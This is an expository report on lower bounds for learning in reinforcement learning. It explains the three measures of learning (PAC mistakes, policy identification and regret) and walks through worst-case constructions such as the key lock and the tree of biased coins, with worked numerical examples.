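# Lower bounds on learning in reinforcement learning, and why agents in large environments fall short of optimality

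## Background: environments, policies and three ways to measure learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. At the start, the agent does not know how its environment will respond. It acts, observes the result and any reward, and acts again. Engineers have applied the method to board games, robots and self-driving cars. More recently, developers of large language models have used it to train models further after they have learned from text.

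Reinforcement learning theorists prove guarantees for particular algorithms and also prove lower bounds, which show that no algorithm can learn with less than a certain amount of experience. To understand a lower bound, a reader has to know what counts as an environment, how the learner gets its data, and what "learned" means. The last of these causes most of the confusion, because the literature uses at least three definitions, and the same learner can satisfy one without satisfying another.

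### Environments and policies

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent is in one of S states and picks one of A actions. It receives a reward, by convention a number between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state at random. The process is called "Markov" because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

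For example, a factory machine has two states, running and broken (S = 2), and a dial with two settings, fast and slow (A = 2). While the machine runs, the slow setting earns 0.8 per step and never breaks it. The fast setting earns 1 per step but breaks the machine half the time. Repairing a broken machine takes one step, which earns nothing at either setting.

A policy is a rule that takes the state (and perhaps the step number) and returns an action or a probability for each action. The value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average from the starting state. An optimal policy has the highest possible value, and an ε-optimal policy has a value within ε of that maximum.

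The total has to stay finite for any of this to work, and there are two usual ways to arrange it. One is to cut time into episodes of H steps each, with a fresh start after every episode. (H is the horizon.) Suppose H = 3 and the machine starts each episode running. The best policy comes from working backwards:

- On the last step nothing afterwards matters, so fast is better, 1 against 0.8.
- On the second step, slow earns 0.8 and leaves a running machine worth 1 more, for a total of 1.8. Fast earns 1 plus a half chance of that last 1, which makes 1.5.
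- On the first step, slow gives 0.8 + 1.8 = 2.6. Fast gives 1 plus the average of 1.8 (still running) and 1 (broken, then repaired), which makes 2.4.

So the optimal policy is slow, slow, fast, with value 2.6. Leaving the dial on slow throughout earns 2.4, which makes that policy ε-optimal for any ε of 0.2 or more. Leaving it on fast throughout earns 2.25, which is 0.35 below the optimum.

The other way to keep the total finite is to use a discount factor γ, a number at least 0 and below 1. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, so no policy can be worth more than 1/(1−γ). That quantity is the discount horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that still matter. It is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. For the machine, always-slow is worth 0.8/(1−γ) and always-fast is worth 1/((1−γ)(1+γ/2)). The two are equal at γ = ½, and always-fast is better when γ is smaller and worse when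 γ is larger.

Anyone who knows the transition probabilities can do this sort of calculation for any finite MDP, though for a very large one it may take too long. The learner doesn't know them. Much of the theory concerns the tabular case, in which nothing the learner finds out in one state carries over to another. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a monograph on this case, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) assume that the learner knows the reward function in advance, but the unknown transitions are still enough to make the problem hard.

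Papers differ in two conventions, which can make the same result look different. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that set much of the vocabulary, rescales every value to lie between 0 and 1. The argument is that a fixed ε otherwise becomes stricter as the horizon grows. Most later papers leave values on their natural scale, up to H or 1/(1−γ). On that scale always-slow is 0.2 short of optimal, and on Kakade's it is 0.2/3, or about 0.07, short. The second convention is whether transition probabilities can change from step to step. Many papers on episodes let them change, as if the machine grew more fragile towards the end of a shift. An algorithm designed for unchanging probabilities can handle this if the state includes the step number, but that multiplies the number of states by H.

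### The learning algorithm and the policy it produces

A learning algorithm is distinct from the policy it learns. In Kakade's definitions, an algorithm maps the whole history of states and actions to the next action, while a policy depends only on the current state and the time. For algorithms that stop learning, Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, divide the algorithm into a rule for acting while learning, a rule for when to stop, and the policy it outputs when it stops.

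An algorithm might run the machine on fast for 50 episodes, count the breakdowns, work out the best policy for the estimated breakdown rate, and stop. If all goes well, it outputs "slow, slow, fast". Optimality is a property of that output in one particular environment, while the amount of data needed is a property of the algorithm. The amount of data is only interesting across many environments, because an algorithm with "slow, slow, fast" written into it from the start would need no data for this machine but would do badly on others.

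The distinction matters because people sometimes use theorems about optimal policies to predict what trained agents will do. A trained agent learns from a finite amount of experience, so the reliability of these predictions depends partly on how far from optimal the agent may be.

Kakade also distinguishes between an agent that does not know how its environment works and one that knows the rules perfectly, as in chess or Go, but lacks the computing power to work out their consequences. The first agent needs samples to get information it cannot get any other way. Many programs for games like chess and Go also learn from simulated play, and the number of samples is then a proxy for the amount of computation. But a method that reasoned directly from the rules would avoid any limit on samples, so lower bounds on samples constrain learning most when the environment is unknown.

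### Three kinds of access to an environment

How much data a learner needs depends on how it may collect the data, and Kakade's thesis sets out three arrangements.

The hardest setting is one unbroken stream of experience. The agent cannot go back to an earlier point and try again, and all its losses count, including those it incurs while learning. For example, an agent that runs a machine has to break it to find out how long a repair takes.

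An easier arrangement allows resets. The agent still has to go where its actions lead, but it can return to a starting state, or to one drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Episodic learning works this way, with a reset every H steps. According to *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009), in 1994 Fiechter gave the first proof that an agent can learn to act near-optimally from a polynomial amount of experience. That proof relied on an action that returned the agent to a fixed start. Later algorithms such as E³ and R-MAX do not need such an action.

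The easiest setting for the learner is a generative model, a simulator that takes any state and action the learner chooses and returns a sampled next state. Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng introduced the idea in 1999. The learner can sample what happens when the machine is broken without having to break it first, so the problem of reaching informative states disappears and only the statistical problem remains. This is still much less than knowing the MDP, because each query returns one random draw rather than the underlying probabilities.

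These arrangements can be ranked by how freely the learner can choose which states to sample. A learner with a generative model can imitate one without it by querying only the states the other would have visited. So if no algorithm can find a good policy from fewer than n samples with a generative model, none can do it from fewer than n steps of an unbroken stream either. Conversely, an algorithm guaranteed to find a good policy from n steps of a stream can also do so with n samples from a generative model. Chen and colleagues add an arrangement outside this ranking, offline learning, in which the learner gets a fixed log of somebody else's experience and can't collect more.

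### Convergence in the limit

Early theorists mostly studied whether an algorithm eventually learns to act optimally. The best-known result concerns Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. Under certain conditions, including that the learner keeps trying every action in every state, these estimates converge to the optimal values as the number of steps goes to infinity.

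A guarantee of convergence in the limit is reassuring, but as Strehl and colleagues note, it guarantees nothing about performance after any finite amount of experience. Chen and colleagues make a related complaint that asymptotic analysis holds the number of states and the horizon fixed while the data grow without end, which hides how the amount of data needed depends on them. Suppose one algorithm's error after n samples is S/n and another's is 2^S/n, where S is the number of states. Both errors converge to zero, but with 100 states the first algorithm needs 100 samples to bring its error down to 1, while the second needs more than 10³⁰.

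### Three finite-time measures

The measures that replaced convergence are easiest to define for episodes. Write V* for the value of an optimal policy and V(π) for the value of a policy π, both averaged over the starting state. If the learner follows policy πₖ in episode k, its shortfall in that episode is

Δ(k) = V* − V(πₖ),

which lies between 0 and H.

**PAC-MDP mistakes.** "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from the theory of supervised learning. Fix an accuracy ε and count the episodes, over the whole infinite future, in which the learner falls short by more than that:

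N(ε) = the number of episodes k = 1, 2, 3, … with Δ(k) > ε.

An algorithm is PAC-MDP if there is a polynomial F such that

P[ N(ε) > F(S, A, H, 1/ε, log(1/δ)) ] ≤ δ.

In words, with probability at least 1−δ the learner makes a polynomially bounded number of mistakes in total. Each mistake counts the same, no matter when it happens or how bad it is.

For an unbroken stream of experience, the count is over time steps, and the discount horizon replaces H. A step is a mistake if the value of the algorithm's future behavior from the current state is more than ε below the best possible value from that state. An agent that mistakenly enters a region with no reward and no exit therefore makes no further mistakes by this count, because nothing it could do there would be any better.

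**Policy identification.** Here the learner experiments for as long as it likes, stops after τ episodes and hands over a policy π̂. The requirement is

P[ V* − V(π̂) ≥ ε ] ≤ δ,

and the cost is τ. Rewards lost along the way count for nothing. This suits training in a simulator, where a thousand crashes cost only electricity.

**Regret.** The third measure adds up every loss:

Regret(K) = Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(K).

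Regret is the total reward an optimal policy would be expected to earn over K episodes minus the total expected from the learner's policies. It can never exceed HK. If it grows more slowly than K, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Papers bound either expected regret or a level that regret stays below with probability 1−δ.

Two learners on the factory machine show how the measures differ. The first leaves the dial on fast for 100 episodes, then switches permanently to the optimal policy. Its regret reaches 35 and stops growing, and it makes 100 mistakes at ε = 0.1. The second always leaves the dial on slow. It makes no mistakes at ε = 0.25, and someone who wanted a 0.25-optimal policy could use its policy from the first episode. But it loses 0.2 in every episode, so its regret grows linearly and reaches 200 after 1,000 episodes.

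### How the measures come apart

Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) point out in *Unifying PAC and Regret* that many PAC algorithms behave like the second learner by design. They stop learning once they have found an ε-optimal policy, and may then stay ε/2 short of optimal in every later episode. An algorithm can therefore satisfy a bound on mistakes at one accuracy while its regret grows in proportion to K.

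A learner can also fail in the opposite way, with low regret but infinitely many mistakes. Suppose it follows an optimal policy except in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the square numbers, when it explores and loses 1. By episode K it has explored about √K times, so its regret is about √K. After 10,000 episodes it has lost 100 in total, or 0.01 per episode. After a million it has lost 1,000, or 0.001 per episode. This is excellent by the standard of regret, but the explorations never end, so for any ε below 1 the number of mistakes is infinite, and the policy in use never converges to the optimal one. Even a learner that explores only in episodes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and so loses just 20 in the first million episodes, makes infinitely many mistakes. Dann and colleagues proved more generally that for any regret bound that goes to infinity, however slowly, some learner satisfies it on some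 MDP while making infinitely many mistakes.

No algorithm can guarantee both a finite PAC bound and sublinear *expected* regret, as a simple example shows. Consider episodes of a single step with two actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0 at random. The first action gives 1 with probability 0.55. The second gives 1 with probability 0.50 in world one and 0.60 in world two. Suppose a learner has a finite PAC bound at an accuracy finer than 0.05. In world one the second action is a mistake, so with some positive probability β the learner tries it at most N times. Now consider the same learner in world two. Only the results of those tries can distinguish the worlds, and each result is at least 0.8 times as likely in world two as in world one (the worst case is a zero, with probability 0.40 against 0.50). So with probability at least β × 0.8ᴺ the learner also tries the second action at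 most N times in world two, where it is the better one, and loses an average of 0.05 in every other episode. This probability may be tiny, but it does not shrink as the number of episodes K grows, so expected regret grows in proportion to K. To have sublinear expected regret in both worlds, a learner must keep trying the second action indefinitely.

The solution is to require small regret only with probability 1−δ. Dann and colleagues defined a stricter standard, Uniform-PAC, under which the bound on mistakes must hold for every ε at once, and they built an algorithm that meets it. With probability at least 1−δ, such a learner converges to optimal policies, makes finitely many mistakes at each accuracy and has regret of order √K. In the remaining cases, it may keep making mistakes forever.

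### From low regret to a good policy, and why not back again

Low regret does deliver a near-optimal policy, by a trick that Chen and colleagues set out. Run the algorithm for K episodes and then pick one of the K policies it used, uniformly at random. The expected shortfall of the chosen policy is the average of the K shortfalls, which is the expected regret divided by K. A quantity that is never negative exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ (this is Markov's inequality), so with probability at least 1−δ

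V* − V(π̂) ≤ E[Regret(K)] / (δK).

If the expected regret is at most C√K, the right-hand side is C/(δ√K), and K = C²/(δ²ε²) episodes are enough for accuracy ε.

The square-number learner shows why the policy should be picked at random. After 10,000 episodes, 100 of its policies are bad, so a random pick has a 1% chance of being bad. Picking the most recent policy would give a bad one, because 10,000 is a square.

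The number of episodes this trick requires grows as 1/δ², so cutting the chance of failure to 1% multiplies that number by 10,000. Algorithms built for identification can need only a factor of log(1/δ), which is less than 5 at the same confidence level.

There is no such conversion in the other direction. An identification algorithm may use arbitrarily bad policies before it stops, and the policy it returns may be almost ε short of optimal. Continuing to use that policy can lose up to ε per episode indefinitely.

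The best approach is to choose ε for a particular K. Suppose an algorithm makes about 1/ε² mistakes, each losing at most H, and falls short by at most ε in each remaining episode. Its regret is then at most about H/ε² + εK. If H is held constant, this sum is smallest when ε is near K^(−1/3), which makes it of order K^(2/3). For a million episodes that is roughly 10,000, whereas a good regret algorithm would lose something like 1,000, ignoring constants. Dann and colleagues showed that no better conversion can remove this gap.

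### What a worst-case lower bound asserts

Most of the lower bounds in this field are minimax bounds, and their meaning depends on the order of two phrases. The typical form is: *for every* learning algorithm *there is* an environment in a certain class on which its expected regret after K episodes is at least L(K). In symbols,

inf over algorithms, sup over environments M in the class, of E_M[Regret(K)] ≥ L(K).

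The algorithm comes first and the environment second, so the bad environment may be a different one for each algorithm.

In a simple example, the learner opens one of two doors in each episode. One door always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. In the first episode the learner doesn't know which is which, and it opens the left door with some probability p. Its expected loss in that episode is p if the right door has the reward and 1−p if the left door does. These two losses average ½, so every algorithm has an expected loss of at least ½ in one of the two environments. An algorithm that chooses the first door by tossing a fair coin and then remembers which door gives the reward has an expected loss of exactly ½ in both, so the bound cannot be improved. Bounding the worst case from below by the average is a standard technique, and Chen and colleagues use it on much larger families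 of MDPs.

Swapping the phrases makes the claim false, because no single environment makes every algorithm lose at least ½. If the reward is behind the left door, an algorithm that always opens the left door loses nothing. Likewise, for any MDP, some algorithm happens to play the optimal policy from the first step. A minimax bound therefore gives no figure for any particular environment. It limits the performance an algorithm can guarantee when we know only that the environment belongs to the class.

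A particular problem can be much easier than the worst case. For a problem with one state and several noisy actions, the best possible worst-case regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds. When every wrong action is clearly worse than the right one, a standard algorithm's regret grows only logarithmically. The hard cases are those in which the actions are almost equally good. Guarantees for algorithms also describe the worst case, and Strehl and colleagues warn that theirs can be too conservative for MDPs that people meet in practice.

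The class of environments matters as much as the quantifiers. A learner that already knows something about its environment faces a smaller class, so the old bound may no longer apply to it. Kakade mentions the extreme case, in which the agent knows the probability distribution from which its environment is drawn. The worst case is then no longer relevant, and the remaining problem is a formidable computation. But Kakade also remarks that the distribution has to resemble the environments that actually arise.

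A lower bound can also understate how hard learning is, so theorists look for an algorithm whose guarantee matches the bound. For episodic tabular MDPs, guarantees and lower bounds had matched for some years except for logarithmic factors. Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026) removed those factors in *Closing the Log Gap* with an algorithm whose worst-case expected regret stays within a constant multiple of the lower bound once K is large enough.

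## Why the data needed grows with the number of states

In the tabular case, an agent has no information about a state it has never visited, so the data it needs must grow with the number of states. Algorithms with proven guarantees give an upper limit on how fast that need grows, and lower bounds show how much any algorithm could improve on that limit.

### Algorithms that keep track of what they know

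Two well-known algorithms with such a guarantee are E³ ("explicit explore or exploit"), which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 1998, and R-MAX, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002. Both divide the environment into a known part, where the agent has enough data to predict the effects of its actions, and an unknown part.

The lecturer John Langford, in *Reinforcement Learning on MDPs*, sets out a version of E³ for a horizon of H steps. A state becomes known once the agent has tried every action there at least n times. From its counts in the known states, the agent builds two models. The exploitation model keeps the actual rewards and treats everything outside the known states as a dead end that pays nothing. The exploration model pays 1 for leaving the known states and nothing for anything else, so the value of its best plan is the probability of getting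 out before the horizon ends. The agent then acts as follows:

- In an unknown state, it takes the action it has tried least often there.
- In a known state, it works out its best chance of getting out. If that chance is above a small threshold, it follows the escape plan until it reaches an unknown state or the horizon ends.
- If the chance is below the threshold, it follows the best plan in the exploitation model.

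An optimal policy earns its reward either inside the known states or after leaving them, and it can earn at most H after leaving. The optimal value is therefore at most the best value available inside, plus H times the best chance of leaving. If the agent would lose more than ε by staying inside, its best chance of leaving must be more than ε/H, which makes exploring worthwhile. Each time the agent leaves, it adds one more try of some action in an unknown state, and after at most nSA such tries no unknown states remain. The agent therefore explores roughly nSAH/ε times, for at most H steps each time, and acts near-optimally on all other steps.

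R-MAX needs only one model. It treats each pair of a state and an action as unknown until the agent has tried it m times, and until then it gives the pair the highest value any pair could have, 1/(1−γ). The agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value. In the factory machine with γ = 0.9, all four pairs of a state and a dial setting start at 10. This overestimates the value of an untried setting, so the agent keeps choosing it until it has enough data to lower the estimate. Researchers call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent no longer needs separate plans for exploration and exploitation, because the action with the highest estimate either is good or will lead to new information.

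Strehl and colleagues proved that R-MAX, with high probability, is more than ε short of optimal on at most about

S²A / (ε³(1−γ)⁶)

steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The formula is a product of three quantities. There are SA pairs to learn about. Each needs about S/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) tries. And because the agent's chance of reaching an unknown pair within one discount horizon may be as low as about ε(1−γ), each try may take about 1/(ε(1−γ)²) steps to come about.

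The extra factor of S in the number of tries comes from estimating where an action leads. With S possible next states, there are 2^S sets of next states, and R-MAX needs a good estimate of the probability of every set. The number of samples this takes grows with the logarithm of 2^S, which is proportional to S. If each action can lead to only a few states, this factor disappears.

It also disappears for Delayed Q-learning, an algorithm that never estimates transition probabilities. It stores a single number for each pair, an optimistic estimate of the pair's value. After m tries of a pair, it averages the rewards that followed plus the discounted estimates for the states that followed, and lowers the stored number if the average is clearly below it. Since every successful update lowers an estimate by at least a fixed amount, and no estimate can fall below zero, the number of updates is finite.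 The bound is about

SA / (ε⁴(1−γ)⁸)

steps. This is linear in S but worse in the other quantities. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is the smaller of the two when S exceeds 1/(ε(1−γ)²), which for γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 means more than 10,000 states.

Prior knowledge can lower both bounds. An agent may start with an upper limit on the value of each state-action pair that is tighter than 1/(1−γ). If the limit for an action is more than ε below the optimal value of its state, R-MAX will almost certainly never try that action, because another action in that state always looks better. The factor SA in R-MAX's bound then shrinks to the number of pairs that the limits do not rule out.

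### The key lock

Keeping track of unknown states matters most when the reward comes at the end of a long sequence of correct actions. Langford illustrates this with an environment he calls a "key lock", whose states form a chain. In each state, one action leads to the next state and all the others lead back to the first state. In the last state, one action earns a reward of 1, and nothing else earns a reward.

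In a chain of 20 states with 4 actions in each, an agent that acts uniformly at random opens the lock about once in 4²⁰ attempts, or once in 1.1 trillion. Every failure gives the same reward, so the agent gets no hint along the way. A systematic explorer remembers which actions it has tried. It can test any of the 80 state-action pairs within 20 steps of the start, so 1,600 steps are enough to test them all. It needs at most 650 steps to reach the reward. A wrong action in the i-th state uses i steps, and each state has at most three wrong actions, so failures take at most 3 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 630 steps, and the successful attempt takes 20 more.

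Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) remark in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that essentially all the standard algorithms then in use nevertheless explored by simple randomization or some variant of it, and so needed extremely large numbers of samples.

Even the systematic explorer must waste more steps as the number of states grows. Suppose somebody sets the lock by choosing the correct action in each state at random. Any learner then makes at least 1.5 wrong guesses per state on average, because nothing it finds out in one state helps in another. These guesses waste an average of at least 1.5 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 315 steps. Every algorithm therefore has some lock on which it is expected to waste at least 315 steps, by the same averaging argument as with the two doors.

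For a chain of S states with A actions, the same sum is (A−1)S(S+1)/4, which is of order S²A. An agent needs a horizon H of at least S steps to reach the reward, and when H = S the sum is of order HSA. Langford states the bound as Ω(HSA) steps of exploration for any algorithm with E³'s guarantee, where Ω means "at least a constant multiple of". He adds that stronger bounds exist.

### A tree with one slightly better action

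The key lock has no randomness, so the agent learns everything about an action from a single try. When outcomes are random, the agent has to repeat each action many times to find out how good it is, which sharply increases the data needed. Domingues and colleagues built a family of environments that combines random outcomes with a large number of states, and used it to prove bounds on all three measures of learning.

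Each environment in the family has three special states: a waiting state where every episode starts, a good state and a bad state. The other S−3 states form a tree with d levels, in which each action leads to a different branch. With 10 actions and 7 levels, the tree has 1,111,111 states, and a million of them are leaves. An episode goes like this:

- The agent stays in the waiting state for as long as it likes, up to a deadline of W steps. Then it enters the tree at the root.
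- It chooses a branch at each level and arrives at a leaf. Nothing random has happened so far.
- At the leaf it takes one more action, which sends it to the good state or the bad state with probability ½ each. It stays there until the episode ends.
- The good state pays 1 per step during the last R = H − W − d steps. Nothing else pays, so the agent loses nothing by waiting.

For exactly one combination of a time, a leaf and an action, the probability of reaching the good state is ½ + x instead of ½. With L leaves, there are C = W × L × A combinations, and the family contains one environment for each, in which that combination is the better one. The family also includes a reference environment in which all combinations are equally good.

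The construction includes a waiting state because transition probabilities in these environments can depend on the step number, which multiplies the number of combinations by H.

To a learner, this is a row of C coins, at most one of which is slightly biased. The learner can flip one coin per episode, and flipping one coin gives no information about the others.

### The proof

The proof starts with the number of flips needed to tell two coins apart. In n flips, a fair coin gives n/2 heads on average, give or take about √n/2. A coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 + x gives nx more on average. This difference matches the typical fluctuation when n reaches 1/(4x²), so halving x quadruples the number of flips. For x = 1/30, that number is 225. The fair coin then gives 112.5 heads on average, give or take about 7.5, and the biased coin gives 120.

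To make this precise, Domingues and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one observation gives, on average, for the true probability p against a false alternative q:

kl(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−q)).

With natural logarithms, the divergence of a fair coin from one with bias x is at most 4x² when x is at most ¼.

Take any learner that identifies an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1−δ in every environment of the family. Let x = 2ε/R, so that choosing the better combination yields an extra Rx = 2ε per episode.

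**Step 1.** Let environment c be the one in which combination c is better. If the learner's final policy uses c with probability q, it falls short of the optimum in environment c by 2ε(1−q), which is less than ε only if q is more than ½. Let G(c) be the event that the final policy uses c with probability more than ½. In environment c, G(c) must have probability at least 1−δ.

**Step 2: the change of distribution.** Write P₀ and E₀ for probabilities and averages in the reference environment, P_c for probabilities in environment c, and n(c) for the number of episodes in which the learner uses combination c before it stops. The two environments are identical except when the learner uses c, so only those n(c) episodes provide evidence about which one it is in. The total evidence limits how differently the learner can behave in the two:

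E₀[n(c)] × kl(½, ½+x) ≥ kl( P₀(G(c)), P_c(G(c)) ).

On the left, kl(½, ½+x) is at most 4x². On the right, a standard inequality says that kl(p, q) is at least (1−p) log(1/(1−q)) − log 2. Since P_c(G(c)) is at least 1−δ, this gives

4x² E₀[n(c)] ≥ (1 − P₀(G(c))) log(1/δ) − log 2.

So unless the learner would choose c even in the reference environment, it has to use c about log(1/δ)/x² times, up to a constant.

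**Step 3: the sum over all combinations.** The learner uses exactly one combination per episode, so the n(c) add up to τ, the total number of episodes. And no policy can use two different combinations more than half the time each, so the probabilities P₀(G(c)) add up to at most 1. Adding the C inequalities therefore gives

4x² E₀[τ] ≥ (C−1) log(1/δ) − C log 2.

If δ is at most 1/16, log 2 is at most a quarter of log(1/δ), and the right-hand side is at least ½C log(1/δ). Substituting x = 2ε/R gives

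E₀[τ] ≥ C R² log(1/δ) / (32ε²).

**Step 4: counting.** Set the deadline W to H/3 and suppose the tree has at most H/3 levels, which leaves R at least H/3. At least a quarter of the S states are leaves, so C is at least HSA/12. The result is

E₀[τ] ≥ H³SA log(1/δ) / (3456ε²) episodes.

The learner spends all this time in the reference environment, where every policy is optimal. A learner that stopped after one episode would do no worse there, but it would fail in most of the other environments, and it can rule those out only by checking every combination. This is consistent with the earlier point that no single environment is hard for every algorithm, because the theorem covers only algorithms that are reliable across the whole family, which excludes an algorithm that assumes the coins are fair.

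### The bound in numbers

Suppose there are 10 actions and 100 steps per episode, and we ask for a policy within 1 of optimal with 95% confidence. For a million states the formula gives

100³ × 10⁶ × 10 × log(20) / 3456 ≈ 8.7 billion episodes.

The theorem assumes that ε is at most H/24 (here about 4.2), δ is at most 1/16, and H is at least 3d, all of which hold in this example. It also assumes that the number of states fits a complete tree, which a million does not. The nearest size that fits is 1,111,114, for which the bound is about 9.6 billion. Domingues and colleagues extend the result to other sizes, but with an unspecified constant.

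These figures are conservative, because the last step of the proof rounds several quantities down. For the tree of 1,111,114 states, we can use the exact values. With W = 33, there are 60 rewarding steps and 330 million combinations, and the bias is x = 1/30. The inequality in step 3 then requires an average of about 518 tries for each combination, or about 170 billion episodes altogether.

An environment with a million states is not especially large. If 100 yes-or-no features describe a situation, there are 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and the formula gives about 10³⁴ episodes. At a billion episodes per second, that would take more than 20 million times the age of the universe. The formula's conditions only just hold here, because an episode must have at least three times as many steps as the tree has levels. A complete tree of about this size has 31 levels, which requires 93 steps,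 and the episodes have 100. With 110 features, the tree would be too deep for episodes of that length, and this bound would stop growing with the number of states.

In practice, nobody treats each of 2¹⁰⁰ situations separately. In their survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) note that exact tables suit state spaces of moderate size, while large ones need function approximation, which replaces the table with a formula that has adjustable parameters. Langford's much weaker bound implies that very large problems are unsolvable. Because people solve such problems every day, he concludes that the theory needs more assumptions or different ones.

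### Mistakes and regret in the same tree

The theorem concerns policy identification, but the same family of environments also limits the other two measures. For mistakes, suppose an algorithm plays a deterministic policy in each episode and makes at most M mistakes with probability 1−δ. Run it for 2M+1 episodes and take the policy it played most often. In each environment with a better combination, only one deterministic course of action is within ε of optimal, and all others are 2ε short. Since the algorithm played that one in a majority of the episodes, this procedure identifies it. But the theorem says how many episodes identification takes, so M cannot be much less than half that number. For every such algorithm there is an environment in which, with probability greater than δ, it makes more than

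H³SA log(1/δ) / (6912ε²) − 1

mistakes.

For regret, the argument has to choose the bias x differently. In environment c, the learner loses Rx in every episode in which it does not use combination c. If x is large, each such episode is expensive, but the learner soon finds the biased coin. If x is tiny, it may never find the coin but loses almost nothing. The worst case is in between. Comparing each environment with the reference environment, as before, and averaging over all C of them shows that the largest regret after K episodes is at least

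K R x × (1 − 1/C − x√(2K/C)).

This is largest when x is close to √(C/(8K)), a bias just small enough that K episodes are too few to find it reliably. With the same values of W, R and L as before, the result is that for every algorithm there is an environment in which

expected regret ≥ √(H³SAK) / (48√6),

provided that K is at least HSA.

For a million states, 10 actions and 100 steps per episode, ignoring the complete-tree condition, HSA is a billion. Over the first billion episodes, the lower bound on average loss is 0.85 per episode, where the maximum reward is 100. Over 100 billion episodes, the bound is 0.085. Because the bound on total regret grows with the square root of K, reducing the bound on average loss tenfold takes a hundred times as many episodes.

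### How earlier proofs reached a similar bound

Theorists had proved several bounds of this kind before, for other measures and other kinds of access. When Strehl and colleagues reviewed the subject, the best lower bound, which came from Kakade's thesis, grew only in proportion to 1/ε. They raised this to 1/ε² with an environment that amounts to many slot machines side by side. In each of S−2 states, one action gives a fixed reward of ½ + ε. The others give 1 or 0 at random, with a probability of 1 that is either ½ or, for at most one action in each state, ½ + 2ε. After each choice the agent moves to another of these states at random. To avoid mistakes it has to solve all the slot machines, and its total chance of failure δ has to cover all of them. This is why their bound contains log(S/δ) rather than log(1/δ):

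SA log(S/δ) / ε² mistaken steps, up to a constant.

The proof covers only algorithms that always have a deterministic policy and change it only in the state they have just visited, although Strehl and colleagues expected the bound to hold without these restrictions. The bound also does not depend on the discount horizon. Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, removed the restrictions and added a factor of 1/(1−γ)³. They also gave an algorithm whose guarantee matches the new bound up to logarithmic factors, at least when each action can lead to no more than two states. In the same year Mohammad Azar, Rémi Munos and Hilbert Kappen proved a bound of the same order for learners with a generative model, so even a learner that can jump to any state has to sample every state in the worst case.

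*Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Brunskill, 2015) gave the first lower bound for learning in episodes. Its proof also uses slot machines side by side, but each episode leads to just one machine, at random, and a policy's value is an average over all of them. A policy can therefore be ε-optimal even if it is wrong about some machines. Dann and Brunskill showed that a learner's best strategy is to aim for the same probability of solving each machine, and that this still takes a number of episodes proportional to SA.

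Dann and Brunskill's theorem holds only when δ is below about 1/5,000 and ε is below about H/35,000, which for 100 steps means less than 0.003. It also applies only to algorithms that output a deterministic policy. They attribute the narrow ranges to their use of a 2004 theorem on slot machines by Shie Mannor and John Tsitsiklis, which Strehl and colleagues and Lattimore and Hutter also used. Domingues and colleagues avoided that theorem, which let them get explicit constants, much wider ranges and a result that covers randomized policies.

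### Preparing for any reward function

All of these bounds are linear in S, and Delayed Q-learning can succeed with a number of samples that is also linear in S. Learning to earn one particular reward therefore doesn't require R-MAX's factor of S², but a more ambitious task does.

Jin and colleagues studied an agent that first explores an environment without any reward. It then receives a reward function, perhaps one chosen to be as difficult as possible, and must compute an ε-optimal policy from the data it has already collected. The same data must work for any number of reward functions. One motivation is that engineers often adjust a reward function by trial and error until it produces the behavior they want, and restarting learning after each change wastes data.

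For each state and step, their algorithm creates a task in which the only reward is for being in that state at that step. It runs an ordinary learning algorithm on each task to find policies that are good at getting there. It then collects data by following policies picked at random from the whole collection. The algorithm can ignore states that every policy is very unlikely to reach, because a state that the agent reaches at most once in a million episodes can add at most H/1,000,000 to the value of any policy.

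For small ε, the number of episodes is about H⁵S²A/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. Jin and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order S²AH²/ε². This is S times the number of episodes needed to learn for a single reward function known in advance, so an environment with a million states requires a million times as much data.

The reason is similar to the one for R-MAX's extra factor. To evaluate an action for one reward function, an agent needs one number, the average value of the states the action leads to. If the reward could be anywhere, the agent has to know how likely the action is to lead to any given set of states, and there are 2^S such sets.

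The table gives the lower bounds in this report's notation, leaving out constant factors.

| Source | What the bound counts | Lower bound | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langford | Exploring steps | HSA | No randomness needed |
| Strehl and colleagues | Mistaken steps, discounted | SA log(S/δ) / ε² | Deterministic policy that changes only in the state just visited |
| Lattimore and Hutter | Mistaken steps, discounted | SA log(1/δ) / (ε²(1−γ)³) | Any policy |
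| Azar, Munos and Kappen | Samples from a generative model, discounted | SA log(1/δ) / (ε²(1−γ)³) | Learner can sample any state |
| Dann and Brunskill | Episodes before identifying a policy | SAH² / ε², with a limited dependence on δ | Unchanging transitions, deterministic output, very small ε and δ |
| Domingues and colleagues | Episodes before identifying a policy | SAH³ log(1/δ) / ε² | Transitions may depend on the step |
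| Jin and colleagues | Episodes of exploration without reward | S²AH² / ε² | Policy must be ε-optimal for any later reward function |

### How much a learner loses by failing

A learner with less data than a large lower bound requires can still do well. In the tree with 60 rewarding steps and x = 1/30, every policy reaches the good state at least half the time and so earns at least 30 per episode. The best policy earns 32. A learner that never looks for the better combination loses 2, or 2ε, and keeps 94% of the optimal reward. The 170 billion episodes are needed only to gain the remaining 6%.

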